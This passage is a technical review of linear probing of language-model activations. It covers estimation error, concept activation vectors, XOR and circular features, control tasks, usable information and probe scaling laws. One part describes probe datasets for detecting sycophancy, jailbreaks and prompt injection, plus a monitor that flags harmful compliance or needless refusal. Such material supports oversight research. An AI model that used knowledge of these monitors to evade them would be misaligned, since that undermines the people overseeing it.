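With all 3,584 inputs, the multiplier is 0.4 at 1,000 labels, 1.3 at 2,000, 42 at 3,500 and 8.6 at 4,000. It falls below 1 again after about 7,200 labels. An unregularised probe can therefore get worse with more labels, an effect known as double descent. With 100 components and 1,000 labels, the multiplier is 0.11.

The best number of components depends on how much labelled and unlabelled data are available. When unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce, it is best in theory to keep very few components. When labels are plentiful, there is little reason to discard any. When both are scarce, the first stage can't identify the useful directions, so it is again better to keep nearly all the components.

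Njaradi and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews on Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. With 2,000 labels, later checkpoints did best with fewer components, as the theory predicts. Keeping nearly all the components worked best with larger labelled sets, but also with about 100 labels, so fewer labels do not always call for fewer components. Njaradi and colleagues attribute the 100-label result to a weak match between the task and the main directions of variation. They found similar patterns across nine language tasks and two model sizes, and adding errors to the training labels lowered the best number of components. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, so there is little evidence on large models.

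### Concept activation vectors

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied a common kind of probe called a concept activation vector (CAV). A CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from random examples. The concept class is small, with about 50 examples per concept in one widely used image collection, while the supply of random images is practically unlimited. Each new draw of random images gives a different CAV.

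They proved that for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, a fixed set of concept examples and $N$ random ones,

$$\sqrt N\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\Sigma),$$

where $\beta_N$ is the fitted vector and $\beta_\infty$ is the vector it approaches as $N$ grows. Under a further technical condition, the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the weights, falls as $1/N$. As $N$ grows, the fitted offset falls in such a way that each random example counts for about $1/N$ as much while their combined influence stays constant. The random class then acts on the fit as an average over $N$ independent draws, which gives the $1/N$ rate.

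The theorem assumes that the random examples surround the average concept example on every side, that extreme values are rare, and that the offset and the vector converge as $N$ grows. It also treats the concept examples as fixed. A different set of 50 striped textures would lead to a different $\beta_\infty$, and adding random images would not remove that variation. In separate experiments, adding concept examples made the vectors more stable.

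To test the $1/N$ rule, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 vectors at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, repeated this ten times, and described the total variance with a curve of the form $a/N+b$. If the rule held exactly over this range, $b$ would be zero and the variance would fall by a factor of 30. The table gives some of their curves, with the implied fall in variance in brackets.

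| Data | Logistic regression | Hinge loss (support vector machine) | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ResNet-50) | 7.71/N + 0.100 (6.9×) | 3.01/N + 0.488 (1.6×) | 7.24/N + 0.011 (21×) |
| Film reviews (BERT) | 4.02/N + 0.121 (3.9×) | 2.69/N + 0.215 (2.2×) | 2.42/N (30×) |
| Census records, concept "male" | 6.74/N + 0.281 (3.1×) | 4.63/N + 0.470 (1.9×) | 9.19/N + 0.105 (7.6×) |

For CLIP, a model that links images and text, the logistic curve at one layer was 6.72/N + 0.079.

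Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as $1/N$ everywhere. This describes the difference of means well on images and text, but it is less accurate for the other two estimators. By $N=300$, the constant makes up about 80% of the fitted variance for logistic regression on images and 98% for hinge loss. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit of large $N$ at a fixed number of dimensions. The experiments included SmolLM2, a language model with 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, and 300 examples are far from that limit. Doubling $N$ in this range may therefore not halve the variance of logistic regression.

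#### The TCAV score

Researchers often use a CAV to compute a TCAV score, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The TCAV score is the share of inputs from a class, such as zebra photos, for which a small step along the CAV would raise the model's score for that class. With a CAV for stripes, a TCAV score near 1 suggests that stripes count in favour of "zebra", and 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

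The variance of this score often levelled off as $N$ grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs for which a step along $\beta_\infty$ would have almost no effect. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each effect, and for these inputs even a tiny change in the vector can flip it. If the limiting effect is exactly zero, the sign remains equally likely to be positive or negative however large $N$ becomes. Testing more zebra photos may not reduce the variance either, because all the photos share the same CAV and their signs can flip together. If a fifth of the signs flipped together, the score would jump between, say, 0.5 and 0.7 from one run to the next.

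An effect of exactly zero should be rare, though, and an input whose effect is only close to zero eventually stabilizes. The fitted curves also suggest a simpler cause for part of the plateau, which is that the CAV itself keeps varying. At one BERT layer, the variance of the logistic TCAV score levelled off at 0.023 (a standard deviation of 0.15), but the logistic CAV was still varying there too. With the difference of means at the same layer, both variances levelled off at practically zero.

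Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as possible to get a stable direction. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random examples into several sets and averaging the scores from each, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of sets. Averaging makes the result repeatable, but it can't correct an error that all the small sets share.

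### Measuring the error

The most direct way to measure estimation error is to draw several separate training sets, fit a probe to each and compare the results, but this requires many labels. Teams with a single dataset can use the bootstrap. They draw examples from the dataset with replacement until they have a new set of the same size, refit the probe, and repeat this a few hundred times. Each refit should repeat every step that used the data, including the choice of penalty.

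The units to draw are independent groups of prompts, because prompts written from one template or about one fact tend to share their errors. For groups of $m$ prompts whose errors have correlation $\rho$, a set of $n$ prompts is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when estimating an average. A set of 1,000 prompts made from 50 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 within each template, is worth about 95. A bootstrap that draws single prompts would treat it as 1,000 and report far too little variance. Each group also has to stay on one side of the split between training and test data.

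The bootstrap can overstate a probe's estimation error when the probe has many weights. On average, a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, or about 6,300 out of 10,000. By Cover's count, a probe with 3,584 weights can usually fit random labels on 6,300 points but not on 10,000, so the refits may be much less stable than the original probe. Fitting one probe to each half of the data avoids the duplicates, but it measures the error at half the sample size.

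Whichever method a team uses, it should compare both the scores and the directions of the refitted probes, because one can be stable without the other. In Sur and Candès's simulation with 4,000 examples and 800 inputs, their formulas imply that probes fitted to separate samples would all be about 73% accurate, against 79% for the true weights. Their accuracies would hardly differ, yet the cosine between any two of them would be only about 0.71. (Two random directions in 800 dimensions typically have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so 0.71 is still far from chance.)

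Duplicated information gives a more extreme case. If two coordinates of the hidden state are nearly identical, one probe may put all its weight on the first and another on the second. The probes give every text almost the same score, but the cosine similarity between their weight vectors is 0. This is harmless if the probe is only used for monitoring, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to add the direction to hidden states to change the model's behaviour, or to claim that it represents a concept. Correlating the two probes' scores on held-out texts shows whether the probes differ on real inputs or only along directions in which the hidden states barely vary.

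The test set adds noise of its own, which no amount of training data reduces. If a probe is right on a share $p$ of $k$ independent test items, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

An accuracy of 0.8 measured on 100 test items has a standard error of 0.04, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.013. Two probes tested on the same items should be compared item by item, because both tend to fail on the hard items and this shared noise cancels in the difference.

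Picking the best of many layers on a small test set adds upward bias to the accuracy estimate. If 30 layers all had a true accuracy of 0.8 and their errors on 100 items were independent, the best would score about 0.88 by chance. Real layers make similar mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller. Gao and colleagues avoided it by choosing the layer on validation data and reporting its accuracy on separate test data.

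## What a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe cannot learn some labels, however many examples it trains on. In the simplest case, a hidden state holds two yes-or-no features, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is whether they agree. For instance, $a$ might indicate whether a sentence's subject is singular, and $b$ whether its verb is. The opposite label, whether the features differ, is their exclusive-or. Reversing a label doesn't change how hard it is to predict.

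### Exclusive-or

Suppose that all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common. The label is then $y=ab$, and because $a^2=1$, its covariance with $a$ is

$$E[a\cdot ab]=E[b]=0.$$

The covariance with $b$ is zero for the same reason. The best linear map is therefore zero, and the approximation error equals the label's full variance. The AUROC is 0.5 for any weights, because $w_1a+w_2b$ takes two opposite values when the features agree and two opposite values when they differ.

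The four combinations form the corners of the square from Cover's count, and no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. A line can still classify three of the four correctly by cutting off a single corner. Logistic regression doesn't find such a line, because weights of zero minimise its loss.

A linear probe can solve the problem with one weight if it receives the product $ab$ as a third input. Lee and Kondor (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, 2026) embedded two such features in 64-dimensional vectors. A linear probe reached 50.1% balanced accuracy, and a quadratic probe, which also receives all squares and pairwise products, reached 100%.

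The probe's accuracy depends on the balance of the data. If $b$ is 1 in 90% of the texts, a probe that reads only $a$ predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, but it is wrong on every text where $b$ is −1.

A model can also compute the product and add it to the residual stream, where a linear probe can read it. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in models. Marks argued that this should make ordinary probes fragile. If $b$ never varies in the training texts, a probe meant to read $a$ might read the exclusive-or instead, and its predictions would reverse when $b$ changed. In the small network studied in *Compressed Computation*, reading the exclusive-or took much larger weights (up to 13.3, compared with 4 for a single feature), so a penalty on large weights would favour the single feature.

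Grammatical agreement is a natural example. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes on the subject and 30 on the verb in three Pythia models, then used the 60 scores to predict whether the two words agreed in number. The table gives the AUROC for three ways of combining the scores.

| Model | Linear | All pairwise products | One product of two weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
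| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The linear combination scores above 0.5, presumably because singular and plural words are not equally common. The version with all the products can represent everything the single product can, but it has 1,891 coefficients instead of fewer than 200. It ranked its training examples almost perfectly but did worse on new ones. Approximation error limits the linear version, while estimation error limits the version with all the products.

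### Days in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, within a two-dimensional plane of the hidden state. The months form a circle too. If the days are evenly spaced, day number $k$ sits at

$$\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\big).$$

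Any single direction in this plane captures half of the circle's variance. Suppose that a researcher numbers the days from 1 to 7 and fits one linear output to those numbers. Even with unlimited data, the best fit gives these readings:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Best linear reading | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

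A linear fit with one output for the day's number explains 66% of the variance. Its worst errors are on Monday and Sunday, which are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering. With two linear outputs, one for the cosine and one for the sine, the approximation error is zero, and the angle computed from them identifies the day. Engels and colleagues describe such features as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, though not along one direction.

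A linear probe for the yes-or-no label "Tuesday or not", however, works perfectly on this circle, because a straight line can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the other six. A probe for the weekend also works perfectly, because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent.

To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers fitted the two-output probe to the hidden state's top five principal components to limit overfitting. Then they moved the state to another day's point on the circle, replaced everything outside the plane with its average, and ran the remaining layers. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as transplanting the whole hidden state. GPT-2 has the same circle but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so the circle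 alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

They also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the state towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might encode time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times shifted the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by about a minute, while an equally large step out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better understood as seven separate states. Two linear outputs are enough to identify the day, but a time calculated from an angle between two days would have no apparent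 role in the model's predictions.

### The gap between linear and nonlinear probes

To measure how much a linear probe misses, researchers can train a more flexible probe on the same data and compare the two probes' errors. They usually choose a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or two hidden layers. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats a significant gap in error as a sign of a nonlinear representation.

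The noise is the same for both probes and cancels in the comparison. With $A$ for approximation error and $V$ for estimation error, what remains is

$$\text{gap}=(A_{\text{linear}}-A_{\text{MLP}})-(V_{\text{MLP}}-V_{\text{linear}}).$$

Only the first bracket measures nonlinearity. An MLP usually has more weights than a linear probe and therefore more estimation error, so the gap between the two can be zero or negative even when the linear probe misses a lot of nonlinear structure.

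*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) shows how much the result can differ between datasets. It compared the two kinds of probe on two sets of mathematics questions, with 12 combinations of model and experimental condition on each. On the set with 565 examples, the MLP scored lower in 11 of the 12 combinations. On the set with 15,384, it scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight. The two sets also had different labels, so sample size may not explain the whole reversal. (Comparing small and large probes as the number of labels grows is a cleaner test.)

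The gap is also flawed because an MLP may compute the label itself from simpler information in the hidden state. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested for this in CLIP's text encoder, using captions that describe where objects are. On the paper's measure of spatial information, an MLP scored 0.214 at layer 2 and 0.218 when given only an unordered list of the caption's words. Its layer 2 score is therefore poor evidence that CLIP had computed the spatial relation. Logistic regression scored 0.359 on the word list, higher than the MLP.

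The best-known dispute over such a gap concerns a GPT model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Li and colleagues recovered the board from the model's hidden states with nonlinear probes, after linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had done badly. Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with linear probes by changing the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. The colour of a piece depends on whether it belongs to that player and whether that player is black. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of two features, which a nonlinear probe can compute from them but a linear probe cannot. The researchers' choice of labels thus produced a real gap in performance between the two kinds of probe.

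### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that use the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

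| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so the small gain on real tags could easily come from memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting, did little to improve the MLPs' selectivity.

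The trade-off between accuracy and selectivity was harder when predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. An MLP probe reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a simpler bilinear probe, but the MLP's selectivity was −0.7, compared with 6.6 for the bilinear probe. A researcher cannot determine from a selectivity score whether the extra 3.3 points of accuracy came from ELMo or from the MLP.

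Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probed a language model by prompting it for tags, and got 74% of the control task's random tags right. This made the method look less selective than ordinary probes, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A hidden state that clearly identifies each word makes random tags easier to learn, contrary to the usual assumption that the representation contributes nothing to a control task.

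Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the test on 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Linear probes were more selective than MLPs on average, as in 2019. For inflection, such as singular or past tense, selectivity was about 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. For a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", it was close to zero, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that surface correlations explain most of the probes' high accuracy in early layers. The control task may explain part of this result. A word nearly determines its dictionary form, so the real task, like the control task, largely consists of recognising words and recalling their labels. Selectivity near zero is therefore expected even for a model that represents dictionary forms well.

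A better control preserves the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when transplanted into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves any advantage from position but breaks the link between each state and its label. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

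### Description length

Selectivity uses only a probe's final accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count the effort needed to reach it. Suppose one person has the hidden states and their labels, and another has only the hidden states. Their measure is the number of bits the first person must send so that the second can recover all the labels.

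In their online code, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any prediction, at $\log_2K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both people train the same probe on these labels. The sender then transmits the next block, and each label costs fewer bits if the probe gave it a high probability. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels are left:

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1),$$

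where $\theta_i$ is the probe after block $i$ and $S$ is the number of blocks. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

They tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers. Layer 0 of ELMo encodes each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length, real / random tags (thousands of bits) |
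|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed far more data to learn them, so the code for them was longer. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs tested at this layer, while ranking them by code length gave the right order for all ten. A different code, whose length directly includes the description of the probe's weights, gave similar results.

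The online code adds up the probe's loss at every sample size, so it combines approximation and estimation error. In a standard large-sample approximation, each extra weight adds about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits to the code for $n$ labels. If an MLP has 1,000 more weights than a linear probe and eventually encodes each label in 0.05 fewer bits, its code is shorter only after about 174,000 labels. With fewer labels, the linear probe gives the shorter code even though its approximation error is larger. Code length is therefore useful for comparing layers or tasks with the same probe and the same amount of data, but it cannot show how nonlinear a representation is. Researchers still use the method on language models, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

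### What the input already contains

Pimentel and colleagues raised a deeper objection to the whole discussion. If probing measures how much information a hidden state $R$ contains about a label $T$, then the natural measure is the mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about $T$ from knowing $R$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

The model computes its hidden states from the text, and computation cannot add information about the label. It also loses none if different sentences always produce different hidden states, which is almost certain for vectors of real numbers. The hidden states then contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does, so researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the model.

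On this view, asking whether the representation holds the information or the probe has learned the task is a false choice. Any probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one, so researchers should always choose the probe with the lowest loss on new data, however complex it is.

The experiments also show how hard it is to approach a perfect probe. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states with fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector, in 11 languages. They trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best. On parts of speech, BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five languages, by less than 9% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Perfect probes could not produce this result, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word. They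 attribute the cases where BERT did worse to finite training data, so estimation error was large enough to reverse some of the comparisons.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model might make information easier to extract without adding any, and they urge researchers to define "easier to extract" precisely.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They first choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors. Then they measure how much the best predictor in the family gains from seeing $h$:

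$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to y)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}E[-\log f(y)]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}E[-\log f(y\mid h)].$$

The first term is the loss when the predictor must ignore the hidden state, and the second is the loss when the predictor can use it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. For linear regression with a fixed noise level, the result is proportional to the variance the regression explains.

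Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader who cannot break the code can use none of it until someone decrypts it. A model's layers can likewise make information usable by a linear probe, which explains why probe error falls from layer to layer in Alain and Bengio's image classifier.

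For logistic regression, usable information equals mutual information minus the approximation error. The balanced exclusive-or of two features has one bit of mutual information with the hidden state and zero bits of linearly usable information. If the next layer computes the product of the two features and adds it to the residual stream, the linearly usable information rises to one bit.

Xu and colleagues prove that for linear maps of limited size, the error from estimating usable information on $n$ examples shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Richer families generally need more data for the same guarantee. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) applies the idea to current models, tracking how much information from the prompt is available at each layer. But the definition of usable information doesn't determine which family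 a researcher should choose.

### Is the gap an error?

Researchers who want to know what a model represents disagree about whether to restrict probes to linear maps. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this restriction only makes the estimate worse. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) defends linear probes as the more faithful test, because a nonlinear probe might solve the task on its own. In its preliminary experiments, nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers did best.

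One argument for the restriction comes from the architecture. The unembedding is linear, and each layer begins by applying matrices to the (rescaled) hidden state, so a feature along a direction is easy for later layers to use. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) develops a theory of this kind. However, a transformer layer also contains nonlinear neurons. For features equal to 1 or −1,

$$\max(0,\,a+b)+\max(0,\,-a-b)$$

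is 2 if they agree and 0 if they differ. Two neurons in the next layer could therefore read an exclusive-or that no linear probe on the current layer can. If "represented" means that the model itself can exploit the information, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires, then linear readability is too strict a test.

The evidence from trained models nevertheless favours linear features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have nonlinear codes. Researchers have looked mostly with linear tools, which may partly explain why they have found no such case in large language models.

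Interventions cannot settle the matter unless the map is restricted. In the method studied by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), a reversible map turns a hidden state into a set of variables. The researcher replaces one variable with its value from another prompt, reverses the map and runs the rest of the model. If the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts, the model appears to implement that algorithm. Their paper, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proves that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network appears to implement any algorithm. It also reports 100% success on language models with random weights, for a task that requires working out which of two people receives an object. These models could not do the task, so the success must have come from the flexible map.

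Probes must therefore be restricted in some way, but they needn't be linear. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models have identical output scores and neither has redundant dimensions, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift. They argue that a family of probes should therefore be able to express the same readings after such a change. Among families built from a finite number of fixed functions, only polynomials up to a chosen degree meet this condition. Linear probes are degree 1, and adding squares and pairwise products gives degree 2. The argument applies to the final layer, and they note that middle layers may have different symmetries.

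Whether the gap counts as bias depends on the target, and it does if the target is the label itself. In Lee and Kondor's safety-monitoring example, the label marks replies that either comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, which is an exclusive-or of risk and refusal. A linear combination of a risk score and a refusal score had an AUROC of 0.906, and adding one product term raised it to 0.976. For a developer who needs to catch these replies, it doesn't matter whether the model or the monitor computed the product.

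If the goal is instead to measure how well a linear map can decode the label, the best linear map is correct by definition. A more accurate MLP is then not evidence of bias in the linear probe, whose only remaining error comes from its finite sample. In the 100-coordinate example, the approximation error of 0.5 would become part of the finding, because it measures how much of the quantity a linear map cannot read.

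The accuracy gap between linear and nonlinear probes cannot alone establish how a model represents a variable it causally uses. The Othello probes for colour had a large gap because they used the wrong labels, and the weekday circle needed a second linear output. The evidence that the model used the weekday circle came from changing the hidden state with a simple map fixed in advance.

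## Learning curves and what their floor contains

A learning curve shows how a probe's error on held-out text changes as its training set grows. It is the main tool for separating estimation error from the other errors. In the formula for squared error, only estimation error depends on the number of training examples, $n$, so it accounts for the part of the curve that falls. The floor, where the curve flattens, contains the other errors. In the 100-coordinate example, the error is about $0.5+52/n$, so the floor is 0.5. Voita and Titov's description length is essentially the area under such a curve.

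Besides the noise and nonlinearity in that formula, the floor of a real learning curve can include error from wrong labels and from differences between the training texts and the texts the probe is later used on.

### Scaling laws for probes

Most public safety datasets are too easy or too small for a full learning curve. Wu and Wei tested 14 of them and found that a classifier that only counts words separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. With 32 labels, a probe reached 0.90 on half of the datasets. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets with at least a million training examples each. The examples come in minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the words that determine the label.

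They trained probes on 20 base models (language models not yet trained to act as assistants) from five families, using ten different label counts. The table shows how many labels their all-layer probe needed to reach an error of 0.15 on two Qwen2.5 models.

| Task | What differs within a pair | Labels needed, 7B model | Labels needed, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | One name or term in a factual statement | 16,000 | 790 |
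| Sycophancy | Whether the user's claim, which the assistant accepts, is true | 1,400 | 440 |
| Policy violation | The policy clause shown with a piece of content | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| General harm | The few words that make a request harmful | 330 | 36 |
| Jailbreak | The same words, inside a prompt that pushes the model to comply | 61,000 | 1,400 |
| Prompt injection | The same words, inside an email, web page or tool output | 1,600 | 79 |

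With a million labels, the error on the truth task falls as a power law in the model's size:

$$E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For Qwen2.5, $A=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.22$, so each doubling of the model multiplies the error by 0.86. Wu and Wei treat $E(N)$ as the floor and describe the rest of the curve by how far the probe has moved from guessing, at 0.5, towards that floor:

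$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N}.$$

$D$ is the number of labels and $B=3{,}400$. The fraction is the share of the initial excess over the floor that remains. It equals one half at $D=B/\sqrt N$, about 4,800 labels for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 400 for the 72-billion one. When $D$ is large, the excess shrinks as $1/D$, the same rate as the estimation error of least squares.

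For the 72B model, the floor is $0.15\times72^{-0.22}\approx0.059$. With 1,000 labels, $D\sqrt N$ is about 8,500, so the fraction is $3{,}400/11{,}900\approx0.29$ and the excess is about 0.126.

| Model | Floor | Excess at 1,000 labels | Excess at 10,000 | Excess at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| 0.5B | 0.175 | 0.269 | 0.106 | 0.015 |

For both models, the shortage of labels contributes more to the error than the floor does at 1,000 labels, but less at 100,000. Beyond 100,000, more labels could lower the small model's error by at most 0.015, while switching to the 72B model with the same 100,000 labels would lower it by about 0.13.

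The power law for size fits all seven Qwen2.5 models to within 0.012. The formula for labels fits less closely, with a root-mean-square residual of 0.030 and a largest residual of 0.115 over 70 measurements, partly because one value of $B$ has to serve every size. With 790 labels, the 72B probe had an error of 0.15, while the formula gives 0.21. Fitting this model separately moves its halfway point from 400 labels to 240 and lowers the excess at 1,000 labels from 0.126 to about 0.086, which is still larger than the floor.

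The formula underestimates how many labels the probe needs on the 0.5B model. It predicts an error of 0.20 with fewer than 60,000 labels, but the probe needed about 310,000. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small mistake in the predicted error becomes a large mistake in the predicted number of labels. The probe's error kept falling after that, to 0.18 at a million labels, so its true floor is probably a little lower than the measured one.

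Probes on larger models need fewer labels even though they have more weights. The all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on the 0.5B model and 655,360 on the 72B model, yet its separately fitted halfway point falls from 8,200 labels to 240. A plausible explanation is that larger models separate true from false statements along fewer or more prominent directions, which makes the useful direction easier to find.

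The constants also vary between model families. On the truth task, doubling model size multiplies the floor by 0.76 to 0.93, depending on the family, and $B$ ranges from 400 to 3,400. Instruction tuning also changes the constants. For the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, the laws fitted on base models overestimated the last-token probe's error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. A team monitoring a deployed assistant would therefore have to refit the constants.

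### Small and large probes

On the 7B model, the all-layer probe uses 28 layers and has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe. The last-token probe needs fewer labels to approach its floor, but the all-layer probe usually has a lower floor, so the better choice depends on the number of labels.

To fit the last-token probe, Wu and Wei added an exponent $g$ to the label term:

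$$\frac{B^g}{B^g+(D\sqrt N)^g}.$$

For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, $B=304$ and $g=0.61$. The last-token probe on the 32B model is therefore halfway to its floor after about 54 labels, compared with about 600 for the all-layer probe. But the last-token probe improves more slowly once both are close to their floors, where ten times as many labels reduce its excess by a factor of about 4, compared with about 10 for the all-layer probe.

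The measured curves cross where this pattern suggests. With 32 labels, the last-token probe had a higher AUROC than the all-layer probe on every Qwen2.5 model, by 0.28 on the largest. The all-layer probe first overtook it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models.

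Wu and Wei also used models of up to 14 billion parameters to predict where the two curves for the 32B model would cross. They predicted 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. Across 200 random combinations of model, task and label count, choosing a probe by their laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for always switching probes at 10,000 labels.

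Besides having different numbers of weights, the two probes are trained differently, and the all-layer probe reads more of the model. A narrower comparison kept the layer fixed. One probe read only the last token, while the other learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions. With 100 labels, the last-token probe had lower error on all three models tested. With 10,000 labels, the learned weighting was better by 0.025 to 0.046. This is the same trade-off between estimation error and the floor, on a smaller scale.

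### Missing information and wrong labels

A floor can remain because a linear map misses information in the activations or because the information isn't there. To tell these apart, Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe's linear map with an MLP on the same layer. With a million labels and 256 hidden units, the MLP lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.001 across 13 models, with a spread of about 0.01. With so many labels, the MLP's extra estimation error should be small, so nonlinearity probably contributes very little to this floor.

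Reading a different part of the model helped more. At 100,000 labels, probing the best layer instead of the last one lowered the error by 0.018 to 0.085. The all-layer probe's lead of 0.08 on the smallest model also shows that some of what the last-token probe missed was available elsewhere in the model.

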